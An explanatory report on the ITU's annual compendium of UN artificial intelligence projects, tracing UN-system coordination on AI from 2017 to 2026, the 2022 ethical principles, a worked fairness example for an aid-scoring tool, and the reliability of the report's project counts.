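# The ITU's "United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence" Report and the Coordination of AI Work Across the UN System

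## How the UN began listing its AI projects, 2017–2020

*United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, or the Activities Report, is a report in which UN bodies describe their own work with AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's specialized agency for digital technologies, has compiled and published it since 2018. The entries range from software for detecting nuclear tests to research on automation and jobs.

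### A system of separate organizations

The UN system consists of the UN itself, its funds and programmes, such as the children's fund UNICEF, and the specialized agencies. According to the UN, each of these has its own area of work, leadership and budget. The specialized agencies are independent international organizations that joined the system through negotiated agreements, and some are older than the UN. They include the ITU, in Geneva, and UNESCO, in Paris, which works on education, science and culture. A UN entity is any single body of the system that takes part in its own name.

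The heads of the main UN entities meet twice a year in the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), chaired by the UN Secretary-General. The CEB's *FAQ* lists 31 member organizations and dates the board's origins to 1946, when the UN wanted a way to get its decentralized bodies to work together. Two committees support the board. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) deals with policy and programme coordination, and the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) deals with administration and internal operations.

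The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) can agree on a common position, but it cannot order an agency to follow it. The board describes its task as coordination that leaves its members' independent mandates in place. Its older handbook, *The machinery of administrative co-ordination*, says that under the board's predecessor, some agreements among the heads of organizations also needed approval from each organization's governing body, and the system had no way to make those bodies take the same view. Chairing the board also gives the Secretary-General little power to command agencies. When António Guterres proposed closing UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, by the end of 2026, UNAIDS responded with its own reform plan, according to Devex's *How much power does the UN secretary-general have to reform the body*.

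UN agencies could therefore coordinate their AI work only by sharing information and agreeing to cooperate. To avoid repeating another agency's project, an agency first has to know that the project exists.

### How AI reached the agenda in 2017

The ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs technology competitions, held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. Twenty UN agencies joined as partners, and ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) puts attendance at more than 500. The organizers wanted to find uses of AI that would speed up work on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and education. Guterres told the summit that developing countries could gain from AI but also ran the highest risk of being left behind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the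 University of California, Berkeley, described how AI helps tell nuclear tests from natural tremors. Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, suggested a global fund for socially useful AI.

In September, the HLCP discussed a draft paper on AI that the ITU had written with 26 entities. The paper revived the idea of a global fund, and its other proposals included an expert panel, an inter-agency mechanism and a shared data repository. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-fourth session* (2017) records broad support for the panel but disagreement over the repository and the fund. Some members recalled similar ventures that had failed, and several worried that pooling agencies' data in one place could threaten security and privacy. The committee agreed that the ITU should lead further system-wide work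 on AI.

A month later the secretariat of the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) produced a count, based on 287 submissions from 48 UN entities to which it had sent nine questions about their work on new technologies. The *CEB Survey on Frontier Issues* (2017) listed 60 AI activities from 31 entities. That number already depended on judgement. Entities had filed 35 submissions under AI, and the secretariat reached 60 by excluding work it did not consider "frontier" and adding relevant submissions filed under other headings, such as data and transport.

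Research was the largest group of AI activities in the survey, with 18, followed by direct support and programme delivery with 11 and policy advice with 8. Thirty-two of the activities had the equivalent of three full-time staff or fewer, and 23 cost $50,000 or more. Universities were involved in 44 and private companies in 39. The secretariat warned that the survey was not exhaustive, and that much of the innovation it had found, in AI and elsewhere, was still at the proposal or pilot stage.

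The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) discussed AI on 8 and 9 November 2017, together with cyberspace, biotechnology and new weapons. According to its *Summary of deliberations* (2018), the members agreed to draw up a road map for the UN system's engagement with such technologies. It would cover both external work, through advocacy, expert advice and help for member states, and the use of new technology in the UN's own operations.

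### The 2018 edition

The Activities Report grew out of AI for Good, not the CEB's survey. IISD's *Global Summit Focuses on the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing SDGs* (2018) reports that the second summit, in May 2018, generated 35 proposals for using AI. During the summit, the ITU met its 32 UN partner agencies to discuss their roles in AI. It then collected a two-page report from each agency willing to write one. These became ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2018* (2018), which contains reports from 27 bodies, including the ITU.

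Six partners have no entry, including the UN's human rights office and its political affairs department. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Maritime Organization are also missing. Both had reported AI work to the CEB's survey a year earlier, but they did not belong to the partnership. The ITU says in its introduction that the report is not an "exhaustive inventory", in nearly the same words that the CEB's secretariat had used.

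The summit's partners discussed the compendium at a two-hour round table in New York on 24 September 2018. Houlin Zhao, then the ITU's Secretary-General, chaired it. They agreed to share the document with all members of the CEB, who head the organizations of the UN system.

Each entry has four parts: a description of activities, the related SDGs, links, and a contact person. One example is the entry for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network of stations that pick up possible signs of a nuclear explosion, such as tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces. Its computers work out which signals from different stations come from the same event. A program with fixed rules did this, but since 2011 the CTBTO had been developing a replacement, NET-VISA, with Russell and Nimar Arora at Berkeley. NET-VISA uses a probability model that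 can handle uncertainty about both which events took place and their details. In 2017 the CTBTO gave it to its analysts as an aid. It detected 10–15% more events than the old program, with a similar percentage of false alarms. The CTBTO listed only Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, under SDGs, and gave a staff member's name, email address and telephone number as the contact.

Other agencies filled in the same form differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) described seven tools in a line or two each and labelled most with the stage of work. They included a neural network for picking out the important safety notices from about 10,000, and a program staff could use to check whether they were on leave that day. ICAO linked its work to five SDGs. The International Labour Organization wrote mainly about its research on how AI affects employment, and also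 listed an app for monitoring child labour in Kyrgyzstan.

The report is useful as a directory. An official who wants to build a chatbot can find out who has tried it and whom to contact. The report is less suitable for judging how much AI the UN uses, because it counts systems in daily operation, early experiments and studies about AI all as activities. The form also had no field for staff, cost or results. The CEB's secretariat had gathered more information on staff and cost in 2017 than the ITU did in 2018.

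### The 2019 strategy on AI capacity-building

Meanwhile, the ITU was drafting an AI strategy within the CEB. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its thirty-fifth session* (2018) describes the plan that the HLCP accepted in April 2018, which began with shared principles, followed by a framework for the UN system and then concrete actions to help developing countries build their AI abilities. The finished text, the UN Chief Executives Board's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019), is in the record of the board's May 2019 session.

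It contains nine commitments, grouped by how well the drafters thought anyone understood AI's effects:

| State of knowledge | Commitments |
|---|---|
| High certainty, immediate action | Internet infrastructure and national AI strategies; education and retraining; the UN's own expertise in AI |
| More evidence needed | A wider say for developing countries in AI policy; exchange of knowledge; better and more open data sets |
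| High uncertainty | Local AI innovation; regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators allow limited experiments; ethical and human rights safeguards |

Each commitment comes with one or more measures. One provides for annual, published surveys of AI knowledge and capacity across the UN system, so that agencies can share what they know. The Activities Report came closest to meeting this measure, although its entries describe projects and contain little about what agency staff can do. Under the strategy's guiding principles, UN entities should consider other technologies before choosing AI.

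The strategy was weak. Its measures are steps that the UN system "may consider pursuing", and the UN Chief Executives Board put off choosing metrics and responsible entities. As lead agency for the strategy, the ITU became the focal point for "promoting coordinated implementation", but it could only persuade other agencies, not compel them. The International Monetary Fund did not endorse the text, which a footnote on the first page attributes to the scope of its mandate and its specific legal status.

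### The 2019 and 2020 editions

ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2019* (2019) kept the two-page format and grew to 36 agencies. Ten were new, including the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Meteorological Organization. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which had contributed in 2018, dropped out. When the partners met in New York on 23 September 2019, they agreed to share the compendium with the CEB's members again and to make it public.

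The FAO numbered its projects and listed each one's status and usually a partner. Seven were in use, including a program that identifies sharks from a picture of the fin, and six possible ones were still in development or only planned. The FAO also wrote that seven proposed AI principles were an excellent start but insufficient, and that whoever drew up the UN's AI strategy should have training in the technology first.

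The following year the ITU moved towards the FAO's layout. In ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2020* (2020), entries could break an agency's work into projects, with fields for status, AI method, data, partners and SDGs. NET-VISA appears in both formats:

| | 2018 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the entry | Part of a continuous text on all the CTBTO's AI work | Third of seven numbered projects |
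| Status | An aid to analysts since 2017 | "Deployed" |
| Method | An extension of Bayesian networks, explained in prose | "Machine Learning + physics model" |
| Result | 10–15% more events, similar percentage of false alarms | None given |
| Open problem | Replacing the old program completely | Stations without a detailed history |

The new layout made projects easier to compare, but in this case it left out the only figure on whether the software worked. Agencies also used the fields unevenly. The CTBTO filled in most of them, whereas the FAO generally gave a status, a partner and a link. Editing was also light. The CTBTO's first project, on classifying seismic signals, carries the title of an FAO project on crop pests. The ITU said it had taken reasonable precautions to verify the contents, but offered no warranty.

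The 2020 edition was the first to give a total in its introduction. It counted around 260 projects and cases from 36 bodies, "almost 75%" more than the year before. That implies about 150 for 2019, but the 2019 introduction gave no total, and the ITU did not explain how it had counted projects in older entries written as running text. The two entries already described show little of this growth. The FAO's list went from 13 items to 16, and all seven of the CTBTO's numbered projects were already in its 2019 text. Two entries out of 36 are too few to test the ITU's figure, and other agencies may well have added many projects.

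The number of bodies listed stayed at 36, but some of the bodies changed. ICAO and three others dropped out, while UNDP returned and three bodies appeared for the first time, including the human rights office. ICAO's tools disappeared from the list, though there is no sign in it that ICAO had stopped using them.

Each of the three editions consists of a foreword, an introduction and the agencies' own reports, with no chapter that analyses the entries together. By 2020, the ITU was planning to build an online platform with the UN Environment Programme in 2021, including a standardized catalogue of AI capabilities for all UN entities. The partners were due to discuss the new edition online on 21 September 2020, a few weeks before the HLCP created a formal Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence.

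## The inter-agency working group and the 2022 ethical principles

By mid-2020 the HLCP was running two lines of work on AI. The ITU led the 2019 strategy on AI capacity-building, and UNESCO led the work on ethics because its member states had asked it in November 2019 to prepare a global text on the subject. The Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence combined the two, and in 2022 it produced ten principles for the UN's own use of AI.

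### Why the ITU and UNESCO share the lead

A drafting group under UNESCO proposed an inter-agency group on the ethics of AI, with UNESCO as coordinator, for an online HLCP meeting on 29 July 2020. Members liked the idea but disagreed about its scope, according to the CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020). They differed on whether the group should deal only with ethics or also with matters such as privacy and sustainability, and whether it should cover biotechnology and other new technologies, or even internet connectivity. Members also named several entities that might lead it alongside UNESCO.

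UNESCO returned on 1 October with a paper that limited the group to AI and proposed the ITU as co-leader. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, wanted to combine the UN's ethical and technological "pillars". The ITU argued that joining the work on ethics and capacity would make both more effective. The two areas already overlapped, since the ITU's 2019 strategy included ethical safeguards. The committee approved the group, as the CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fortieth session* (2020) records.

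At the same session, the ITU presented a first comparison of existing AI projects with the 2019 strategy to identify gaps. Preetam Maloor of the ITU attributed the gaps to a lack of coordination between agencies, limited resources and uncertainty about how AI would develop. Members wanted the UN system to do more to help governments write AI strategies. They also welcomed the idea of a task force on standards for buying AI.

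The CEB's later summary, CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, describes the group as time-bound, although the decision recorded in 2020 gave no end date. The HLCP approved its terms of reference in March 2021, with four tasks:

- help UN entities exchange information about AI
- strengthen the UN system's own AI capacity
- complement and contribute to existing efforts
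- help entities work together when they support member states in building AI capacity

None of these tasks involves approving or inspecting an agency's AI systems, which the CEB itself had no power to do. Nearly 50 entities joined the group, and smaller teams worked on subjects such as ethics, procurement, education and justice. The group later wrote a white paper on AI governance, and its mandate under the HLCP ended in October 2025.

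### From UNESCO's text to the UN's own principles

The ten principles began as a text for governments. In May 2020 UNESCO published a first draft by 24 experts, whom its Director-General had appointed in their personal capacity, according to the CEB's overview page, *Artificial intelligence*. The HLCP's drafting group, whose 12 members included the ITU, UNICEF and the human rights office, then prepared joint comments from the UN system.

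At the July 2020 meeting, several HLCP members wanted UNESCO's text to be bolder and to call for a stronger international legal framework. Members also asked UNESCO to define AI and ethics and to consider what to do when principles conflict. Ramos replied that the UN system might have no agreed definition of either term, and that including one in the text could distract from its purpose. The HLCP's secretary sent the finished comments to UNESCO's experts on 28 August.

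Governments took over in 2021. Experts nominated by member states met online in April and June to negotiate the text of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States, which was then outside UNESCO, attended as an observer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021). UNESCO's General Conference adopted the non-binding Recommendation in November 2021.

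The UN system had now helped to write a standard for others, and Guy Ryder, who chaired the HLCP, said it had to show its own commitment in practice. UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT) led drafting of a version for UN entities. Clare Stark of UNESCO and Lambert Hogenhout of OICT presented it on 28 July 2022. The HLCP approved the draft, subject to changes reflecting members' comments, and the CEB endorsed the final text in September.

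The 2022 principles adapt UNESCO's list. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also has ten principles, but it combines proportionality and avoiding harm, which the UN version separates. The UN version omits UNESCO's separate principle on public awareness and AI literacy, and replaces its principle on governance by many stakeholders with one on including the people whom a system affects. These changes are better suited to an organization that uses AI itself than to a government that has to regulate it.

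### What the principles require

The CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (the 2022 Principles) apply to an AI system's whole life, including its design, purchase and use. The table uses the document's names for the principles and paraphrases their text in the right-hand column.

| Principle | What a UN entity should do |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | Respect human rights and the UN Charter, and monitor the system's intended and unintended effects |
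| Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | Justify the use of AI and the method chosen, and go no further than a legitimate aim within its mandate requires |
| Safety and security | Find and reduce risks to people and the environment throughout the system's life |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Aim for a just distribution of benefits, risks and costs, and prevent bias |
| Sustainability | Keep assessing environmental, economic and social effects, including those on future generations |
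| Right to privacy, data protection and data governance | Protect people's data and their rights over it, under adequate rules |
| Human autonomy and oversight | Make sure people can override the system, and as a rule leave life-and-death decisions and others that affect fundamental rights to people |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when AI informs a decision about their rights or benefits, and give reasons they can understand |
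| Responsibility and accountability | Make people or legal entities answerable for decisions, carry out audits and impact assessments, and investigate harm |
| Inclusion and participation | Consult affected communities about the system's purpose and risks, and promote gender equality |

The CEB describes the 2022 Principles as guidance for entities to read together with other policies and international law. The Principles do not bind an agency as its own staff rules do. They leave oversight to the organization that uses the AI, and no outside body checks whether it complies.

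HLCP members saw this problem before they approved the text. Some called for strong legal accountability and a way to monitor whether entities followed the principles, according to the CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2022). Members discussed when enforcement would be appropriate, and one proposal was to certify AI systems before use. They also noted that implementing the principles would cost money.

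Stark and Hogenhout agreed that entities needed further guidance and that financing mattered. When presenting the draft, they had already recommended training, technical standards, oversight mechanisms and ways to assess whether a system complied. The meeting's record contains no direct answer on enforcement. Their approach was to agree on general principles first and decide later how to apply them.

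This order has some merit. The Working Group expected a common standard to make it easier for agencies to share data and work together on AI, and the standard could do that without penalties. The World Food Programme (WFP) welcomed the text on 21 September 2022 because the principles gave "greater certainty" in making AI serve people (WFP, 2022). But a shared standard gives little protection to someone harmed by an AI system unless the agency's own rules provide a remedy.

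### An example: deciding who receives aid

UN agencies already use AI on the records of people who receive aid. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registers an average of 100,000 refugees a month and uses AI to look for irregularities in registration, beneficiary and resettlement data. UNHCR (2025) says it does this to direct aid to those who need it most, since duplicate records and false statements can waste resources. Smith (2026) reports in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* that the WFP works with a service that uses photographs of aid recipients to find their records.

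Suppose an agency goes further and buys a tool that scores households by need. Staff look at the score and decide who gets food vouchers. To test the tool for fairness, the agency visits 2,000 households that it knows should qualify, half headed by men and half by women. The tool scores 40 of the households headed by men too low and 80 of those headed by women, so the error rates are 4% and 8%.

Anyone with the data can check those figures. It is harder to decide whether the tool is fair enough to use, because the fairness principle sets no maximum gap. The agency could lower the cut-off score for everyone. More of the women's households would then qualify, but so would some households that need the food less, and a fixed supply would be divided among more households.

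Auditing human oversight has a similar limit. An auditor can confirm that staff are able to override the score and can count how often they do. But if staff follow the score in 990 cases out of 1,000, the tool may be very accurate, or they may be too busy to question it. The agency also has to decide whether refusing vouchers affects a family's fundamental rights, as it surely does when the family doesn't have enough food. If it does, a person should normally make the decision about the vouchers.

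The other eight principles also combine things that an auditor can check with matters of judgement:

| Principle | What an auditor can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Whether the agency follows up on households it refused | How much hardship from errors is acceptable |
| Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | How a simple rule, such as an income limit, performs on the same households | Whether the tool's extra accuracy justifies using AI |
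| Safety and security | Whether testers can break in or change scores | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Sustainability | The tool's running costs and electricity use | Whether the benefits are worth them |
| Privacy and data protection | Which data the tool stores and who can open them | Whether it needs sensitive data at all |
| Transparency and explainability | Whether families receive notice and reasons | Whether the reasons are clear enough for a family to challenge |
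| Responsibility and accountability | Whether a named official is in charge and complaints receive replies | Whether the agency put the harm right |
| Inclusion and participation | Whom the agency consulted, and when | Whether their views had any real influence |

Some requirements conflict. To find out whether the tool disadvantages a religious minority, the agency would have to record people's religion. Rebeca Moreno Jiménez, UNHCR's lead data scientist, told Smith that the agency's data cover people who face persecution and want to stay hidden. Collecting better evidence of fairness could therefore put the same people at greater risk. HLCP members had raised such conflicts in 2020, but the 2022 Principles do not rank privacy and fairness, so the agency has to choose between them.

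An agency also needs access to a system to check it. Stark and Maloor told the HLCP in 2022 that outside developers had built most of the AI systems that UN entities used. The agency cannot explain a decision to a family if the contract does not let it test the tool or see why the household scored low. The Working Group therefore considered its procurement guidelines especially important.

### From principles to agencies' own rules

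About a year after the CEB endorsed the principles, the HLCP and the HLCM decided that the UN system needed something more detailed. They met in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023 and agreed to develop a common framework for the use of AI. The HLCM created a task force under senior officials from UNHCR, the International Fund for Agricultural Development and OICT.

According to the CEB's *Terms of Reference* (2024), the task force's first priority was a model policy for evaluating, directing and monitoring AI in line with the 2022 Principles. The second was to find ways for agencies to pool technical skills and knowledge, and to study whether the UN system could build a shared platform for generative AI, which produces text or other content on request. The task force had until autumn 2024.

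The Federation of International Civil Servants' Associations, which represents UN staff, had seats on the task force. Its representatives expected the policy to be "operational", meaning that it would give organizations concrete guidance for their own use of AI, according to Razali and Eales in *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System*. This expectation was reasonable, because the 2022 Principles require agencies to carry out impact assessments but include no instructions for doing so.

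The HLCM met the deadline by adopting a Framework for a Model Policy on the responsible use of AI at its session in Bern on 3 and 4 October 2024. The CEB's *HLCM 48th Session Final Report* (2025) lists the framework as a major outcome. The framework is a template, so each agency still had to write and adopt its own rules. The task force also produced the CEB's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), which warns that agencies in a decentralized system may duplicate one another's work on AI.

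UNHCR's AI approach of August 2025 names the 2022 Principles as one of its foundations. It lists eleven principles because it counts the right to privacy and data protection as two. It turns several into procedures. Staff are to assess an AI project's risks and impact at the first planning stage, check data and models for bias, and involve affected people in design and testing. A review board examines the system's security and compatibility with UNHCR's other technology. The agency's chief information security officer keeps a register of all technology-based applications, including those that use AI.

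UNHCR is developing a tool to find delays in its procedure for deciding who is a refugee, and says the tool is not meant to automate those decisions. It gives less detail about its checks for false statements by aid recipients, and mentions no way for a refugee to contest a mistaken flag, an omission that matters for transparency and accountability. UNHCR was still setting up a unit to coordinate and oversee its AI work. The document is partly an appeal to donors, and ends by inviting companies, foundations and governments to fund AI projects.

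Other entities have adopted strategies or guidance for individual users. The WFP's strategy for 2025–2027, which WFP (2025) calls the first of its kind for the UN, sets out plans for using AI across its operations to save resources and respond faster. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025) covers staff and contractors, including when they use personal devices for work. It addresses a difficulty raised by Khuloud Odeh, the ITU's chief information officer, who told Smith that AI use is hard to control and that employees will probably experiment even without their employer's support.

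The UN Secretariat's internal rules cover AI unevenly. Secretary-General's bulletins set some of its main internal rules. The United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Bulletins (SGBs)*, an online list with entries up to 2024, includes a data protection and privacy policy from March 2024 but no bulletin on AI. For peacekeeping staff, however, the United Nations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) sets out a procedure for one use of AI, drawing on the 2022 Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN's principles on trustworthy information.

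## What the report counts and how far the figures can be trusted, 2021–2026

The number of projects in the Activities Report rose from 228 in the 2021 edition to 729 in the 2024 edition. The ITU treats the increase as a sign that the UN system is adopting AI quickly. That may well be right, but the total also depends on which agencies reply, how fully they reply and what they call a project.

### How the ITU compiles an edition

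Since 2021, each edition has included an executive summary that analyses the entries together. According to the ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024), each UN entity updates its chapter from the previous edition, or writes a new one if it is joining. The ITU then puts the chapters into a common format, extracts selected data and analyses them on five indicators: the SDGs a project addresses and its partners, type, subject and status.

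If an entity sends no update, the ITU reprints its old chapter, as it did for seven of the 47 entities in the 2023 edition. If one of the seven had closed a project in the meantime, the project could still count towards the total.

As in 2018, the ITU says that the report is not an exhaustive inventory. It calls the report a tool for collaboration, and the method is good enough for that because agencies know their own work. The method is weaker for statistics because it includes no outside check on whether a project exists or works.

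Even obvious mistakes can last for years. The CTBTO's project on seismic signals had the title of an FAO project in 2020 and still had it in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2022* (2023). The entry is otherwise informative, labelling the project a proof of concept, naming the data and methods, and describing a plan to replace the current classifiers with a deeper neural network.

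No participating body left between the 2021 and 2024 editions. The same 40 appear in 2021 and 2022, seven joined in 2023, and six joined in 2024. The list still has gaps, such as the civil aviation agency ICAO, which dropped out in 2020 and has no chapter in the 2024 edition.

### The totals and their dates

| Edition | Released | UN entities | Projects | Projects per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
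| 2021 | December 2021 | 40 | 228 | 5.7 |
| 2022 | March 2023 | 40 | 281 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 47 | 408 | 8.7 |
| 2024 | July 2025 | 53 | 729 | 13.8 |

The ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2021* (2021) listed fewer projects than the 2020 edition, which had around 260, although more agencies took part. The ITU suggested that agencies were running shorter experiments, or that many of the earlier activities had been meetings and conferences. It had also introduced a standardized submission form. The drop therefore doesn't show that the UN was doing less with AI in 2021.

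Since the 2022 edition, the year in the report's title has been earlier than its year of release, and the ITU has used both years to date its figures. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) gives 406 projects for 2023 and 729 for 2024, while the 2026 report of the same title gives those totals for 2024 and 2025. A reader could therefore take the 2024 total to be either 729 or 406.

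The ITU accepted material for the 2022 edition until December 2022 and for the 2023 edition until 30 April 2024. The 45% increase between them therefore took about 16 months, or roughly 32% a year.

The ITU's reports give two slightly different totals for 2023. The foreword and summary of the 2023 edition both give 408 projects, but the foreword to the next edition, ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), gives 406. The ITU may have removed duplicates or corrected a miscount. The difference barely changes the growth rate, since the increase to 729 is 79% from 408 and 80% from 406. Sources also disagree on the 2021 total, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence* gives as 226.

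The ITU still described the report as annual in March 2026, but in late June its web page for the series, *UN Activities on AI Report* (2024), showed the 2024 edition as the newest.

### What the projects do

In the 2024 edition, 84% of projects named at least one SDG, according to UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs. Most of these projects named several. The five most common goals were:

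- decent work and economic growth (Goal 8)
- industry, innovation and infrastructure (Goal 9)
- reduced inequalities (Goal 10)
- peace, justice and strong institutions (Goal 16)
- partnerships (Goal 17)

The goals that needed more attention were clean water, clean energy, responsible consumption and production, life below water and life on land, the same five that the ITU had identified in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 edition, the ITU suggested that agencies might be using the report to find gaps and design projects to fill them. The list did not change in the next two editions, which gives little support to this idea, although agencies may have added water or energy projects without changing the ranking.

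The top of the ranking is less stable. Climate action was among the top five goals in 2021, dropped out in 2022, returned in 2023 and dropped out again in 2024. The ITU linked its return to the urgency of the problem and the investment it needed. Both reasons still applied a year later, so the ranking probably also depends on which agencies write long chapters and how many goals they tick.

Software and reports are the most common outputs. In 2023 about 13% of projects that stated an output focused on data sets. By status, 65% of projects were ongoing, 22% were completed, 4% were in development and 9% were in other categories. "Ongoing" can describe a tool in daily use, a training course or an unfinished study.

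Four projects in the UN's online database show how much the entries vary. ITU's Early Warning Connectivity Map uses AI to find people who live outside mobile coverage and so cannot receive disaster alerts by phone. According to the ITU, by March 2026 the map had results for 33 countries, and the agency was training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar. The paper gives no figure for how many more people now receive warnings.

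ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* (2025) describes three other projects. In South Africa and Lesotho, the UN Convention to Combat Desertification tested deep learning on satellite images to monitor mining sites. UNICEF supports Cboard, a tool that turns text into speech for people with speech and language impairments. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) uses AI to turn speech into text in international diplomacy. The article gives no results for any of them. Performance figures like those the CTBTO gave for NET-VISA in 2018 are more useful than these descriptions for judging whether a system works.

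Sameer Chauhan, director of the UN International Computing Centre, told Smith that "very few" of the UN's more than 700 pilots reach fruition, and that very few achieve the outcomes people expected. This is one official's impression, without a success rate, and many entries in the Activities Report are studies or courses, not pilots. But Chauhan's organization provides digital services to agencies across the UN system, so the view deserves some weight.

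### Why the increase is hard to interpret

The largest increase the ITU reported came between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The project numbers by partnership in the table below are estimates because the sources give only rounded shares. Nearly 60% of projects had partners in 2023, and nearly 45% did in 2024.

| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN entities | 47 | 53 | +13% |
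| Projects | 408 | 729 | +79% |
| Projects per entity | 8.7 | 13.8 | +58% |
| Projects with partners | About 245 | About 328 | +34% |
| Projects with no partner listed | About 163 | About 401 | +146% |

The six new participants account for little of the growth. Their chapters fill only about 17 of the edition's 500 pages, so most of the increase must have come from agencies that were already in the report and listed more projects.

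The chapter lengths suggest that a few agencies can make a large difference. The World Bank Group's chapter grew from 12 pages to 54, which accounts for almost a third of the whole report's growth in pages. The WFP's chapter shrank from 16 pages to 5, although the agency had adopted a strategy for using AI across its operations. Pages are a poor measure of projects, since one entry may be much longer than another. Still, it is unlikely that the World Bank's AI work more than quadrupled while the WFP's fell by two-thirds.

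Suppose an agency has 20 AI projects but lists only 8 of them one year, because the person responsible is new or busy. The next year a colleague lists all 20. The UN total rises by 12, the same as if the agency had started 12 new projects.

In both the 2022 and 2023 editions, the ITU attributed some of the changes in its data to staff turnover and the level of reporting. In 2022 it wrote that the higher project count "could signify" a greater emphasis on AI, but in 2023 it wrote that the increase "demonstrates" it. The earlier wording was better because the totals cannot show how much of the growth is real. Some of it probably is, since generative AI became much easier to use in this period.

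With project start dates, the ITU could count how many of the additional projects began after the previous deadline and how many were older work that agencies had not reported. The 2022 edition came close by identifying 84 of its 281 projects as new, but a project that is new to the report may have been running for years.

The UN listed about a third more projects with partners, but the total number of projects it listed rose by 79%. UN DESA reports increases of 37% for projects with governments, 35% with academia, 39% with civil society and 56% with other international organizations. Each kind of partnership therefore became a smaller share of the total.

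Agencies may be building more tools alone, which would increase the risk that several of them pay for the same chatbot. Or they may have left the partner field empty more often. An agency trying to avoid duplication would need to know which explanation is correct.

### What the report leaves out

None of the five indicators measures money, people reached, accuracy or harm. The CTBTO's entries in the 2022 edition have fields for data, skills and unsolved problems, but none for a budget, a risk assessment or compliance with the 2022 Principles. Some agencies may mention these in their descriptions, but the ITU does not analyse them. A system that influences who receives food aid and an app that transcribes speeches would each count as one project.

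Collecting more information would take time, and agencies might report less if the form were longer. But in 2025 the ITU listed its own AI activities and assessed each one's strategic priority, growth potential, risk, funding and resource needs, and considered whether to expand, maintain or end it. It counted more than 100 activities, whereas the average entity in the 2024 edition listed about 14 projects. The ITU is a technology agency and probably has more AI work than most, but a careful search inside other agencies might well raise their numbers too.

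According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), participants from outside the ITU in a dialogue on AI governance also wanted more than a list, and urged the UN to set up a system-wide reporting framework by 2026. The framework would track progress and hold institutions accountable to global standards, similar to existing climate reporting.

### The 2024 report on operational use

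The HLCM's task force on AI produced a more practical survey in 2024. Its report on operational use, revised on 6 December, separates AI "activities and initiatives" from "use cases and solutions". The activities include studies, courses, strategies and competitions. The use cases are applications of AI, grouped by the material they handle, such as text, numbers, maps, sound or images. The Activities Report counts both in a single total.

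The task force also looked at how agencies choose and run their systems. Its report includes a questionnaire that a group of UN technology staff wrote for deciding which uses of AI to prioritize, and a list of risks that WIPO uses to evaluate commercial AI products. Agencies can apply both before spending money. The case studies include a human resources chatbot that agencies worked on together, and AnswerMate, a tool from the International Labour Organization's training centre that retrieves relevant documents before generating an answer.

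This is more useful than a directory for a manager who has to buy or build a system. The report also identifies ways agencies could save money together, such as joint vendor agreements. But it was a single study, and the AI tools that agencies use were changing quickly. The Activities Report has less detail on how to run a system, but it covers more years and names people to contact.

### From a report to a database

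The ITU had wanted an online version of the Activities Report since 2020, and in the 2022 edition it promised one that contributors could update in real time. The UN AI Resource Hub opened on 15 December 2025. UNDP, the ITU and UNESCO built it for the Working Group, drawing on the report.

The main improvement is a standard set of categories for describing projects. The printed report is arranged by agency, so a government official in Lesotho looking for relevant work has to search 500 pages. The database can be searched by region, sector or theme, so the official could find the mining project without knowing that a desertification body ran it. The ITU also plans to add a generative AI search interface.

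Agency staff can now sign in with an official UN email address and add or edit an activity without waiting for the next edition. Each entity has a focal point for its entries. According to the UN AI Resource Hub (2025), the aims include better coordination and less duplication.

The UN AI Resource Hub's activity template has fields for start date, maturity, number of people trained, policy changes and beneficiaries. If agencies fill these in, it will be easier to distinguish new projects from newly reported ones and to see what some of them have achieved. The template has no fields for budgets, risk assessments or the 2022 Principles.

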